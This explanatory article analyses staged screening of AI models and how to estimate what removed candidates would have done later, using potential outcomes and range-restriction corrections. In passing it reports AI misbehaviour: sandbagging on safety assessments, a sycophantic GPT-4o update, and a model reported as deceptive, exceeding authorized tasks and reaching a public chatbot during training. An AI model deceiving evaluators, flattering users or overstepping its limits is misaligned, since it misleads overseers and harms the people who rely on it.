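# What early screening of AI models removes: estimating how the removed models would have done later

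## How AI models are tested in stages, and what a removal leaves unseen

In staged testing, developers put candidate AI models through a series of tests, each longer or more expensive than the one before, and drop some candidates after each. They do this while training models, when choosing which model to offer to users, and when checking a model for dangerous abilities before release. The practice is older than AI. Doctors use a cheap blood test to decide who needs a scan, and banks use a credit score to decide who gets a loan. Staged testing saves a lot of money, but a model that fails an early test usually never takes the later ones, so nobody finds out whether it would have failed those too.

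A gate is a test or decision that determines which models go on to the next stage, and a removed model is one that a gate stops. The later stages are all the training, testing and review that an admitted model would still have to pass. A removed model's counterfactual outcome is the result it would have had if admitted. If every removed model would have failed, the gate saved money and lost nothing. This is hard to check because a gate is meant to avoid paying for the tests that would give the answer.

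*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025), on testing AI systems for office work, recommends a small first stage (3 runs of 20 samples each, for example) to eliminate most models, then 9 more runs for the best two or three. Suppose a company has 20 candidates. Fully testing all of them takes 20 × 240 = 4,800 trials. Testing in stages takes 20 × 60 trials in the first stage and 3 × 180 in the second, or 1,740 in total, a little over a third as many. The three finalists still get 240 trials each, but the company eliminates the other 17 after only 60 each, so it makes its largest cut using its least precise measurements. If the trials are independent, a model that truly succeeds half the time will usually score between 37% and 63% in the first stage.

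### Three pipelines

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what it does, over hours or months. Researchers try many configurations and track each run's loss, a measure of prediction error. They may stop runs that lag behind, sometimes by an automatic rule. *Pretraining and adapting a language model on a dependency-free stack* (2026) describes a reproduction of the small language model GPT-2 in which a separate program halts a run when three evaluations in a row are more than 5% worse than a reference value at the same step. Where the reference values are interpolated rather than measured, the program can only raise a warning, because a mistaken halt would waste a run of several days.

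Other teams let an AI system decide which runs to stop. In *LLMZero* (2026), a language model compares each training run's curve with that of the best completed run every 15 minutes, then decides whether the run should continue. Across four tasks, it stopped 62.1% of runs before completion, which cut the use of graphics processors (GPUs) by an estimated 40–60%. That estimate doesn't measure how many of the stopped runs would have overtaken the best one. *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry* (2026), which forecasts failures from a handful of statistics, recommends that a person review every case before a run is stopped, because its forecasts make errors in both directions and runs near the boundary are the hardest to classify.

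*Small Experiments, Cheaper Decisions* (Chavarro Polania, 2026), a small study, shows how badly an early ranking can mislead. Twelve configurations of a small language model each trained for five minutes and then for ten on two different machines. Nine went on to a second ten-minute run, four to an hour, and three to 12 hours. At 12 hours, one configuration came first on both machines and with both random seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in training). After five minutes, it had ranked 10th of 12 on one machine and 8th on the other, so a rule that kept the top half at that point would have removed it. It stayed in partly because Chavarro Polania had named it beforehand as the reference, based on an earlier study.

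The winner started slowly because it was the largest of the three finalists, and a larger model processes less text in a fixed time. In a two-minute trial run, the smallest model tested processed about 82 million tokens (word fragments) and the eventual winner about 20 million. A five-minute test therefore favours small models, regardless of how they would do later. Each stage used new seeds, so the change in ranking is not purely an effect of longer training. The 12-hour stage used 144 GPU-hours, while continuing all nine configurations from the ten-minute stage would have used 432. Chavarro Polania says the 432 figure is no evidence that the skipped configurations could not have overtaken the winner.

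Live trials of search engines take time and show real people a product that may be worse. Le, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, describe how LinkedIn screens up to hundreds of candidate models before any user sees their results. Engineers replay a sample of past queries through each candidate and have a language model grade the relevance of the results from 0 to 4. Only candidates that pass go into an A/B test, in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Engineers don't have to wait for clicks to accumulate during screening, and the time needed to select candidates fell from two weeks to three days. In one case they caught a 16% drop in the retrieval of good results for company queries before users saw it.

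Le and colleagues estimate that human graders would cost at least 154 times as much as the grader in this system. The grader is less reliable than the human experts it replaces, so some removals will result from grading errors. On Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, it agrees with the experts at 0.72 for job search and 0.73 for people search, while the experts agree with each other at 0.78 and 0.83.

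A larger uncertainty is how users would have reacted to a rejected candidate. During one production incident, the rate of poor matches rose 40% in a week, while the nearest measure of user behaviour barely changed. Le and colleagues treat this as a reason to monitor relevance as well as clicks, which seems right for catching breakdowns. But the incident also suggests that a candidate's low relevance grade is not enough to predict how users would have responded. The paper reports two experiments in which relevance and daily use rose together, but both involved versions that reached users.

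Safety testing also moves from less demanding tests to more demanding ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes how the AI developers in that industry body test for abilities that could help someone make a biological weapon or attack computer networks. Comparing a new model with older ones on automated benchmarks takes days. Testing for skills that experts regard as bottlenecks, such as laboratory technique, takes a few days to a couple of weeks. The most demanding option is to simulate a threat more or less from end to end, for instance by having novices attempt laboratory tasks with and without the model's help. The Forum doubts that developers could feasibly do this for every model. Some tests run in parallel, so the order is looser than in the other two pipelines. Several companies have published safety frameworks that tie decisions about safeguards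 and release to such results.

### Removing a model and clearing a model

Developers drop training runs that score low, but a low score on a safety assessment of dangerous knowledge makes a model easier to release.

A removing gate takes a model out of candidacy, while a clearing gate lets it proceed towards use without closer scrutiny. According to the Frontier Model Forum, models that developers expect to remain well below the frontier of general ability "typically bypass" the full assessments, on the grounds that the early screening is enough evidence of lower risk. Some developers also let a model skip the full assessments if its training computation is below a set threshold, with exceptions for specialised models such as those trained mainly on biological sequences.

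Later test results are missing in both cases, but mistakes are more likely to be noticed at a clearing gate. When a removing gate discards a good model, usually nothing draws attention to the error. When a clearing gate passes a dangerous model, the model goes into use without the test that might have caught the problem, and an incident may eventually reveal it. The Frontier Model Forum notes that developers may for this reason send more models than necessary to further assessment. It also lists reasons to distrust a low score at a clearing gate, including that the model may have refused to answer or deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. A low score gives a model no advantage at a removing gate, where it leads to removal.

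### Twenty models and a set of brain scans

*NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) used 29,538 brain images to test language models that accept images. The models had to tell tumours, stroke, multiple sclerosis and other abnormalities apart from one another and from normal scans. Twenty models took the first test, on 30% of the images. Only the models kept after that test took the second, on a further 45%, so there are no second-test results for the models removed. The finalists took a last test on the remaining 25%, which the team had kept out of all earlier decisions.

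The paper's introduction and methods give the cuts as 20 to 11 to 6. Its results list 12 models in the second phase and nine in the last, so eight models dropped out first and three more after them. The main score, macro-F1, runs from 0 to 1, gives each diagnosis equal weight and counts a refusal to answer as a miss. A few rows from the results show the pattern:

| Model | First phase | Second phase | Final phase, no examples | Final phase, with examples |
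|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.573 | 0.573 | 0.577 | 0.594 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.527 | 0.511 | not run | not run |
| MedGemma 1.5 4B | 0.398 | 0.391 | 0.419 | 0.557 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.376 | not run | not run | not run |
| Qwen 2.5-VL 32B | 0.342 | 0.360 | 0.358 | 0.205 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.334 | not run | not run | not run |

Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues did not select models on score alone. They removed Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored 0.376, but kept Qwen 2.5-VL, which scored 0.342. About 13% of Claude's answers broke the required format, which counted against it, though Grok 4 did worse on format and went through with a higher diagnostic score. The researchers also wanted a spread of model families and few near-duplicates. The second cut departed further from the ranking, removing GPT-4.1, GPT-5 Mini and Grok 4 even though each had a higher score than four of the nine models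 that stayed. The team cited cost, long answers, format errors and weakness on particular diagnoses, and wanted to keep several open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These reasons are sensible, but they mean that a removed model did not always score badly, so anyone estimating its later results needs to know why it was removed.

This table shows what statisticians call selection and censoring. Selection means that the models with final scores are not a fair sample of the original twenty, because people chose them partly for how well they had done. Censoring means that observation of a case ends before its outcome is known. The record of Claude Sonnet 4.5 is censored after the first phase, so it contains only one real measurement.

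How much the removals hide depends on whether the prompt included worked examples. Without examples, scores hardly changed from phase to phase. No model's score moved by more than 0.031 between the first phase and the second, so a removed model's first score seems a decent guide to its second, though this stability is known only for models that stayed in. The final phase added a prompt with 20 labelled example images. MedGemma 1.5 4B's score rose by 0.138 and Qwen 2.5-VL's fell by 0.153, and nothing in their earlier scores pointed to either change. If examples had moved Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its first-phase score by as much as they moved those two models, it would have finished between about 0.22 and 0.51. Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues acknowledge that the final comparisons are conditional on the models that passed the earlier phases.

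Before the first phase, the team dropped another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, after it mistook brain scans of stroke patients for chest images showing pneumonia in preliminary testing. It is not one of the twenty and has no score in any phase. Removals this early can be missing from a published record altogether, and this one is recorded only in a remark in the text.

### A removed model can be tested again

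Banks and hospitals have the same problem, but it is harder for them to solve. A bank that turns down an applicant cannot later find out whether that person would have repaid a loan made at that time. If a doctor orders no scan, the patient will be older, and perhaps sicker, by the time anyone reconsiders. But an AI model is a file, so its owner can keep the weights and run the omitted test much later on exactly the same model. The owner can even reject a model and still send a copy of it through the later tests.

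Running the removed models on the brain-scan benchmark's final set would be cheap. Testing Claude Sonnet 4.5 without examples would cost about $50, based on some 7,400 images at roughly two thirds of a cent each, the cost that Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues recorded in the first phase. Testing with examples would cost several times more, since each query includes 20 extra images; for GPT-4o, the cost per image rose about sixfold. Four of the eight models removed first are open-weight (Gemma 3 27B, MedGemma 27B and two Llama 3.2 models), and the image collections and evaluation code are public. The other four run on their owners' servers, so outsiders can retest them only as long as the owners offer them.

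Finding out how a model would have done later takes much more compute if someone stopped its training run early, because the finished model does not exist. Somebody has to resume training from a saved copy, or start again if nobody saved one. In the schedule that Chavarro Polania used, running one more configuration through the 12-hour stage would have taken 48 GPU-hours, which is small only because the models were small. The same problem arises wherever the later stages of testing include further training.

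Developers mostly cannot find out how a removed model would have done in deployment. To learn how people would have responded to a rejected search model, LinkedIn would have to give it to them, and by then the job postings, queries and rest of the product would have changed. If a developer held a model back because it seemed dangerous, releasing it to check would expose people to the harm the screening was meant to prevent.

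## What it means to say a removed model would have failed anyway

The claim that a removed model would have failed anyway is about tests the model never took. Statisticians write such claims in terms of potential outcomes. Each case has one outcome for every possible decision about it, and only one of those outcomes happens. In *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025) use potential outcomes to describe automated decisions about people, such as which defendants stay in jail before trial. In their notation, D is the decision and Y(d) is the outcome a person would have under decision d.

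For a gate, let D = 1 if the gate admits a model and D = 0 if it removes it. Let Y(1) = 1 if the model, once admitted, would pass every later stage, and Y(1) = 0 if it would fail at least one. Removed models have a value of Y(1) too, but nobody observes it. (Researchers call such data selective labels, because a decision determines whose outcome anyone records.) The washout share is the fraction of removed models that the later stages would also have stopped:

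washout share = P(Y(1) = 0 | D = 0)

The vertical bar means "given that". "Washout" is a label for this quantity, not an established term. The closest equivalent in medical testing is the negative predictive value, the fraction of negative results that are correct, if we treat the later stages' results as the truth.

The definition uses passing and failing instead of final scores because every model either would or would not pass all the later stages, but some would never get a final score. A model that would fail the third of four stages would have no fourth-stage score even if the gate had admitted it, so "the average final score of the removed models" may be undefined. *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification* discusses the same difficulty in medical trials, where some patients die before researchers can measure their quality of life at two years. Those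 patients have no score at all, unlike patients whose forms were lost.

### Two hundred candidates

Suppose a developer starts with 200 candidates. The gate removes 80, and 120 go on to the later stages, where 30 pass. Suppose 8 of the 80 removed models would have passed if admitted. The other 72 would have failed anyway, so the washout share is 72 out of 80, or 90%.

| | Would pass the later stages | Would fail a later stage | Total |
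|---|---|---|---|
| Admitted | 30 | 90 | 120 |
| Removed | 8 | 72 | 80 |
| Total | 38 | 162 | 200 |

A real developer would know the numbers in the first row and the total of 80, but not how the 80 divide.

A washout share of 90% is weaker evidence for the gate than it appears, because most of it comes from the difficulty of the later stages. Of all 200 candidates, 162 (81%) would fail, so a gate that removed 80 models at random would have a washout share of about 81%. It would lose about 15 models that could have passed, while the real gate loses 8. A washout share is therefore hard to interpret without the failure rate among all candidates, which is also unknown while the removed models' results are missing.

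Drug companies screen molecules in much the same way. In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) model that process statistically and judge each screening step by how much it raises the ratio of good candidates to bad ones. In the 200-model example, the gate raises the ratio of models that would pass to models that would fail from 0.23 (38 to 162) to 0.33 (30 to 90). It keeps 79% of the models that would pass (30 of 38) and 56% of those that would fail (90 of 162). Dividing the first percentage by the second gives the factor by which the ratio improves, 1.42. If the two percentages were equal, the gate would do no better than removing models at random, but its washout share would still be 81%.

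The table treats each model as certain to pass or certain to fail. Later tests are noisy too, so the same model might pass one run and fail another. The washout share is then the average probability that a removed model would fail. If each of the 80 removed models had a 10% chance of passing, the share would still be 90%. About eight would pass if all 80 went through the later stages, but they would be no better than the other 72, so the developer would have no better group to recover. If the gate removed models by their scores, their chances of passing probably vary, without all being 0% or 100%, and are highest for the models that a slightly more lenient gate would have admitted.

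### Why a lower washout share can be a loss or a benefit

Suppose six of the eight removed models that would have passed are sound and two are harmful. Of the 80 removals, 72 were then redundant, 6 lost sound models, and 2 stopped harmful models that the later stages would have missed.

The washout share counts the last two groups together, as removals that changed the result, although the developer regrets losing the six sound models and is glad to be rid of the two harmful ones. A gate that removed 72 hopeless models and 8 others would have a washout share of 90% whether those 8 were sound or were dangerous models that nothing else would have caught. In the example, if a sound model is worth v and releasing a harmful one does damage h, the gate does more good than harm when 2h is greater than 6v, or h is more than three times v, leaving aside the money saved on testing.

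"Redundant" here means only that the later stages would have stopped the model too, and those stages can be wrong. Some of the 72 may be good models that the gate wrongly rejected and a later test would have wrongly rejected too. Scannell and Bosley make this point about drugs. Each stage of research checks the decision made at the previous one, but it only imperfectly predicts whether regulators would approve the drug, which is what the company wants to know.

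An update that OpenAI released in April 2025 is close to a real example of a harmful model that later tests missed. The update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it a few days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision.

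Suppose the expert testers could have stopped the update before the A/B test. Stopping it would have been right, but the update would have passed the A/B test, so removing it would have lowered the testers' washout share. Anyone who judged the testers by how often the later tests agreed with them would have counted this correct decision as a mistake. One episode isn't enough to show how reliable such testers are. Their worry was vague (none of them explicitly named sycophancy), and OpenAI doesn't report how many other updates felt slightly off to someone and turned out fine.

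The gate changes the final set only by removing models that would have passed the later stages. At a washout share of 100%, there are no such models, so the same models reach the end with or without the gate.

The gate can still be worth having because the models it removes don't go through the later stages. At 180 further trials per model, as in the office-work example, removing 80 models saves 14,400 trials. The gate also reduces early exposure, meaning the harm a model can do while people are still training or testing it. That harm can also occur outside A/B tests. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes an agent that reached a public chatbot during a training run in September 2026, although OpenAI had designed it to work offline.

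### How disagreement between tests lowers the share

Two tests rarely rank the same models in exactly the same order. The more the rankings differ, the more of the removed models would have passed the later test, and in a simple case there is an exact formula for how many.

Suppose every model has an early score and a later score, and that together the two follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve extended to two dimensions. Their correlation, ρ, is 1 if the scores rise and fall together exactly and 0 if they are unrelated. The gate removes every model below the median early score, and the later stage fails every model below the median later score. Meyer (2009), in *The Bivariate Normal Copula*, gives the probability that a model falls below both medians as 1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/2π, a result he traces back to Stieltjes in 1889. (Arcsin(ρ) is the angle, in radians, whose sine is ρ.)

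Half of all models are below the early median. Subtracting those that are below both medians leaves the models that the gate removes but the later stage would pass, which make up 1/4 − arcsin(ρ)/2π of the total. Dividing by one half, the fraction removed, gives the median-cut formula:

P(pass later | removed) = 1/2 − arcsin(ρ)/π

The share of removed models that would have passed is the angle whose cosine is ρ, divided by 180 degrees. The washout share is one minus this. At ρ = 0.5 the angle is 60 degrees, so a third of the removed models would have passed.

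The formula applies only when both cuts are at the median. The last column of the table below still assumes normal scores but uses the cuts from the 200-model example, where the gate removes the lowest 40% and only the top 19% can pass the later stages.

| Correlation between the tests | Removed models that would pass, both cuts at the median | Removed models that would pass, cuts as in the 200-model example |
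|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 20% | 1% |
| 0.9 | 14% | under 0.1% |

When both tests cut at the median, even a correlation of 0.9 between them means about one removed model in seven would have passed the later test. A washout share of 90% would take a correlation of 0.95. With the cuts from the 200-model example, a correlation of only about 0.36 is enough for the same 90%, because so few models can pass the later test. A high washout share is therefore weak evidence that two tests agree, unless a fair proportion of candidates can pass the later one.

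Some disagreement between the stages is measurement error. The first stage in the office-work example has 60 trials. If the candidates' true success rates are spread around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, 60 trials add a random error of about 6.5 points. Even if the later stage measured the same ability without error, the correlation between the two stages would be 0.84, and about 18% of the models removed by a median cut would have passed. With 240 trials in the first stage, that share would fall to about 10%.

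More trials don't help when the early and later tests measure different things. Scannell and Bosley distinguish a test's reliability, which larger samples can improve, from its predictive validity, which is how well its ranking would match the later one if the samples were very large. In the brain-scan benchmark, first-phase scores predicted second-phase scores well, but they predicted scores on the final prompt with worked examples poorly.

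Researchers who train language models often measure agreement differently, by the fraction of pairs that a small experiment puts in the right order. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes on 25 collections of text and found that the ranking at a single small size picked the better of two collections about 80% of the time. *Signal and Noise* (2025) points out that this measure is Kendall's tau, a standard rank correlation, on a different scale. For normal scores, Meyer gives tau as (2/π) arcsin(ρ), so the fraction of pairs in the right order is 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π, which is one minus the result of the median-cut formula. If scores are roughly normal, a test that orders 80% of pairs correctly therefore has a correlation of about 0.81 with the later result. If a team used that test to drop the lower half of its candidates, one in five of the dropped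 candidates would have finished in the upper half.

Developers should not simply aim for the closest possible agreement between early and later tests. Two multiple-choice exams with the same quirks will agree closely, and the washout share will be high, even if both reject sound models. According to Scannell and Bosley, a screening step can look successful because its results match those of the next step, without raising the proportion of drugs that regulators would approve. Conversely, a safety check for something no later test covers will have a low correlation with the later results, but covering that gap may be the reason for having the check.

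### Admitted unchanged, trained further or repaired

Potential outcomes make sense only if the decision means the same thing in every case. *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) states this as the assumption that a treatment does not have multiple versions that lead to different outcomes. For AI models, "if the gate had admitted it" can mean at least three things.

- **Admitted unchanged.** The model goes on as it is and gets whatever any admitted model gets. If the later stages include scheduled training, as they do for a half-finished training run, that training counts as part of them.
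- **Trained further.** The developer gives the model extra training beyond the schedule before it faces the later tests.
- **Repaired and resubmitted.** The developer changes the model in response to the failure, and the new version takes the early test again.

The answers can differ a great deal. Suppose that 8 of the 80 removed models would pass unchanged, and that 35 would pass after repair. The washout share is 90% for the unchanged models and 56% for the repaired ones. To see where the difference comes from, it helps to sort the models by both outcomes at once, much as medical statisticians sort patients by whether they would survive with a treatment and whether they would survive without it:

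| | Would pass after repair | Would fail after repair |
|---|---|---|
| Would pass unchanged | 7 | 1 |
| Would fail unchanged | 28 | 44 |

Repair makes 28 models pass that would otherwise have failed, and makes one fail that would otherwise have passed. A developer who kept only the repaired versions could not fill in this table directly by testing them, because the results would not show which of the two rows each removed model belongs in.

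Repairing a model could realistically spoil it. In September 2026, OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and tended to go beyond the tasks it was authorized to perform. According to Mint, it had also improved on "laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult, and OpenAI had to choose between a more persistent model and one that stayed within its limits. A repair that made Astra more cautious might therefore make it less persistent, and the repaired model might then fail a later test of usefulness that the original would have passed.

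Rai calls the release shelved, while Moon (2026) calls it cancelled in *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The difference in wording may mean little, but whether a removed model can come back matters for the counterfactual. If OpenAI eventually released a corrected Astra and it behaved well, that would be evidence about the repair but wouldn't show how the October version would have behaved.

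Which version to use depends on the decision. The version in which models are admitted unchanged is the right one for judging whether a gate agrees with the later tests, and it is what "washout share" means without a qualifier. Someone deciding whether to give slow training runs more computing time needs to know whether the removed models would have passed after further training. A developer choosing between fixing a failed model and discarding it needs to know whether it would pass after repair, and what the repair would cost. That comparison should also allow for repairing admitted models, since 90 of them failed later in the 200-model example and some of those would presumably pass after repair too.

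### When there are only so many places

A washout share of 90% has a clear meaning only if one model's result doesn't depend on which other models are competing. Liu and colleagues call this "no interference" and list it among the usual assumptions of causal research. It is reasonable when the later stages have a fixed pass mark, since a model that scores above the mark passes however the others score, but it fails when those stages keep a fixed number of models, such as the best two or three. *Operational Dosage* (2024) describes the same effect in trials of services with limited capacity, where one person's outcome depends on who else the trial assigns to the service.

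Suppose the last stage in the 200-model example instead keeps the best 30 models, whatever their scores, and 12 of the 80 removed models would have scored higher than the weakest of the current 30. Any one of those 12 would make the top 30 if the developer readmitted it alone. If the developer readmitted all 80 together, the 12 would also compete with one another, and perhaps only 8 would make the top 30. The washout share is 85% if the developer readmits models one at a time and 90% if it readmits them all together. Readmitting models one at a time can never give the higher share, because a model that reaches the top 30 against more rivals would also reach it against fewer.

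A developer needs the 85% figure to review one appeal against a removal, and the 90% figure to decide whether to abolish the gate. Developers can easily calculate the first when they need the second, because retesting a removed model and comparing its score with the existing finalists gives the one-at-a-time answer.

Limited places also change how much a mistaken removal matters. With a fixed pass mark, admitting all 80 would have given the developer 38 finished models instead of 30. With 30 places, the total stays at 30 and the 8 newcomers replace 8 others, so the developer loses only the difference in quality between the two groups. If the newcomers scored 2 points higher on average than the models they replaced, the average score of the final set would rise by about half a point. A gate that removes many models that could have won a place may do little damage if the candidates are all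 about equally good.

Whether a model is removed can depend on the other candidates even when the screen doesn't rank them. The brain-scan benchmark was meant to have few near-duplicates, so a model's chance of selection depended partly on whether a very similar model was also a candidate. The system in *LLMZero* compares each training run with the best one completed so far, so the same run might survive in a weak batch but not in a strong one.

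## Why the records of surviving models mislead

A developer has to estimate a washout share from the admitted models, which differ from the removed ones if the gate works at all. As a result, some ordinary calculations make the gate look better than it is, and others make it look worse.

### Fixed cut-offs and human judgement

Suppose a developer wants to predict which models will pass the later stages from their recorded features, X, such as an early score. This requires P(Y(1) = 1 | X), the chance that any model with those features would pass, but the data give P(Y(1) = 1 | X, D = 1), the chance among admitted models. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) draws the same distinction for decisions about people, such as bail. Medical researchers have long studied a closely related problem as verification bias,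 as *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) notes. The two chances can differ for two reasons, depending on how the gate makes its decisions.

A fixed cut-off on a recorded score violates the overlap condition, which requires every kind of model to have some chance of admission. For example, a gate might remove 80 models for scoring below 50, all of them in the 40–50 band. Among the models it admits, 48% of those that scored 70–80 pass the later stages, as do 29% of those that scored 60–70 and 17% of those that scored 50–60. These pass rates lie close to a straight line that reaches zero in the 40–50 band, which would mean that all 80 removed models would have failed. But each rate is also about 0.6 times the rate for the band above it, and continuing that pattern gives 10%, which would mean that eight of the 80 would have passed. More results from models scoring above 50 might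 favour one of these patterns, but they couldn't show that it continues below 50.

Human reviewers usually create a different problem, hidden confounding, in which they act on something that is missing from the record but affects the later result. Suppose 100 models have the same early score. Reviewers read some of each model's answers, admit 60 models and remove 40, and 30 of the 60 later pass. There is overlap, since reviewers admitted some models with that score and removed others. Applying the 50% pass rate to the removed models gives an estimate of 20 lost models. But if the reviewers noticed real weaknesses, perhaps only 4 of the 40 would have passed, and the washout share is 90% instead of 50%. If they were only put off by clumsy phrasing that didn't affect later results, 50% may be right.

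D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, calls such unrecorded information "intangibles". He recalls advising a small-loans company that wanted to know whether software could improve on its loan officers. The company could check the cases where the software would have refused a loan that an officer approved, but not the reverse.

A single estimate of how the removed cases would have done requires both overlap and no hidden confounding. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains one only by assuming strict overlap and that outcomes are missing at random among cases with the same recorded features. Developers can reduce hidden confounding by having reviewers write down their reasons, which then become part of the recorded features, X. This doesn't help with a fixed cut-off, because the record already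 contains everything that went into the decision. Statistical corrections such as Heckman's model address hidden confounding by making further assumptions about how the decision and the outcome are related.

De-Arteaga and colleagues studied what happens without overlap, using 83,311 calls to a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Staff decide which calls to investigate, and only investigated calls have a record of whether the authorities later removed the child from home. The researchers altered the data so that staff investigated only the kinds of calls they had been more than 90% likely to investigate, and every other call was harmless. Software trained only on the investigated calls did not learn that the others were harmless. In the unaltered data, the software gave fairly low risk ratings to the calls that staff confidently dismissed, but nobody could check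 those ratings against outcomes.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest filling the gap by assuming that experts are right wherever they almost always make the same decision. That may be reasonable for training software to assist knowledgeable staff, but it is no use for estimating a washout share, because it assumes the share is 100% for the models that the gate always removes.

Errors at a gate can also last. Some gates are predictive models that developers retrain on the results of the candidates the gates admit. According to *Does Scaling Toward AGI Depend on What System-1 Lets System-2 Execute?* (2026), which considers a gate inside an AI system, a candidate that wrongly gets a low score may never be tried, so no result corrects the score.

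A larger record from the same process doesn't help either. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) shows this with a small example. A quarter of cases have a recorded outcome, and half of these outcomes are 0 and half are 1. One rule always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, so each is wrong in half the recorded cases. If every hidden outcome is 0, the first rule is wrong in only 12.5% of all cases and the second in 87.5%. If every hidden outcome is 1, the figures swap. (Mansouri uses a measure that concentrates on the largest errors, but simple error rates make the same point.) The records are identical either way, even with unlimited data. The example lets the hidden outcomes be anything, and a developer can often rule out such extremes, but only by using knowledge from outside the record.

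### Early scores look less predictive than they are

To check whether an early test predicts later results, a developer may calculate the correlation between the two among the models that have both. This correlation is usually too low, an effect called range restriction. Screening has removed the models with low early scores, so the remaining models differ less on the early test, while everything else that affects their later scores varies as much as before.

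With normally distributed scores, a correlation of 0.5 among all candidates falls to 0.33 among those above the median on the early test. A stricter gate lowers it further:

| Correlation among all candidates | Among the top half on the early test | Among the top 15% on the early test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | 0.78 | 0.67 |

This mistake counts against the gate. If a developer put 0.33 into the median-cut formula instead of 0.5, the estimated share of removed models that would have passed would be 39%, when the right answer is 33%. Someone who saw a correlation of 0.25 among three finalists out of 20 might scrap a test that was moderately useful. (With three finalists, chance would swamp the correlation anyway.)

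Similarly, the measured agreement between two AI benchmarks depends on which models researchers compare and on whether they consider the whole ranking or only the top, according to work by Perlitz and colleagues cited in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026). *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (2025) finds that very small benchmarks agree better with the full versions when the models being compared differ more in performance.

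Psychologists met range restriction in hiring, where employers have job-performance ratings only for the people they hired. The usual remedy is a correction known as Thorndike's Case 2. Quantargo's *range.correction*, a page of software documentation, gives it as

R = (rS/s) / √(1 − r² + r²S²/s²)

Here r is the correlation among admitted models, s is the standard deviation of their early scores, S is the standard deviation of the early scores of all candidates, and R is the estimated correlation among all candidates. For the top half of a normal distribution, s is 0.60 times S. Putting in r = 0.33 gives R = 0.50, the correct value. Removed models took the early test too, so developers can usually calculate S if someone kept those models' scores.

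Le and Schmidt (2006) say this correction is by far the most widely used, and that it is appropriate when selection depends solely on the early score. Human reviewers can easily break that condition. Suppose reviewers form their own impression of each model, which is unrelated to its early score but predicts the later result just as well. They add the two together and admit the top half. A model with a poor early score then gets in only if it made a good impression, so the admitted low scorers do better later than low scorers in general. The correlation between early and later scores is 0.5 among all models but 0.27 among the admitted ones, and the correction raises it only to 0.32. The brain-scan team also broke the condition, because it considered cost and variety as well as scores when cutting models, though cost and variety may have little to do with later scores.

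A more elaborate correction, Case IV, allows for selection on a variable that nobody recorded. It assumes that this variable is uncorrelated with later performance once the recorded variables are accounted for. *Revisiting Case IV* points out that this is untestable and may be hard to satisfy. The assumption is clearly false in the example with the reviewers.

Thorndike's correction also assumes that later scores rise with early scores along a straight line, with the same scatter everywhere. In effect, it extends the line that fits the admitted models through the removed ones. If all models below the median would do equally badly later, the correction can give a correlation of 0.5 when the correlation among all candidates is 0.27. *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) warns that selection can make the problem worse, and notes that the people in such studies have been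 selected and have also stayed in the programme long enough to get a performance score. Models with final scores have likewise passed every stage in between, so correcting for the first screening alone may not be enough.

Range restriction doesn't explain every low correlation. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* also describes a test of six models in six settings where they could manipulate people. The average rank correlation between settings was 0.055. Restriction alone could reduce a correlation of 0.5 that far only if the six models varied about a tenth as much as models in general, which seems unlikely.

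### A falling failure rate

A gate can lower the failure rate in later stages even while it removes models that would have passed. In the 200-model example, 81% of candidates would fail the later stages without the gate and 75% of admitted models fail with it, but the gate removes eight models that would have passed. A developer will probably notice the lower failure rate after introducing a gate, and may wrongly take it as proof that the gate removes the right models.

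If all 80 removed models would have failed, the gate would also lower the failure rate to 75%, this time from 85%. The records with the gate in place are the same in both cases: 80 removed, 90 failed later and 30 passed. Without the gate, the two cases would differ in the number of passes per candidate started, counting those 80 models in the total.

| | 8 removed models would have passed | No removed model would have passed |
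|---|---|---|
| Later failure rate, no gate | 81% | 85% |
| Later failure rate, with gate | 75% | 75% |
| Passes per candidate started, no gate | 19% | 15% |
| Passes per candidate started, with gate | 15% | 15% |

A gate that removed models at random would leave the failure rate among admitted models unchanged, so a fall in that rate shows that the gate does better than chance. But the rate can keep falling as a gate gets stricter and discards more good models, so the fall doesn't show how many good models were lost.

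Counting failures over all candidates doesn't solve this by itself, because a gate that removed every model would score a perfect 0%. D'Amour explains that the research that introduced the term "selective labels" measured failures this way. The researchers therefore paired the failure rate with the acceptance rate. In the example, the failure rate is 90 out of 200, or 45%, and the acceptance rate is 60%. Subtracting the failure rate from the acceptance rate gives the 15% of candidates that are accepted and later pass.

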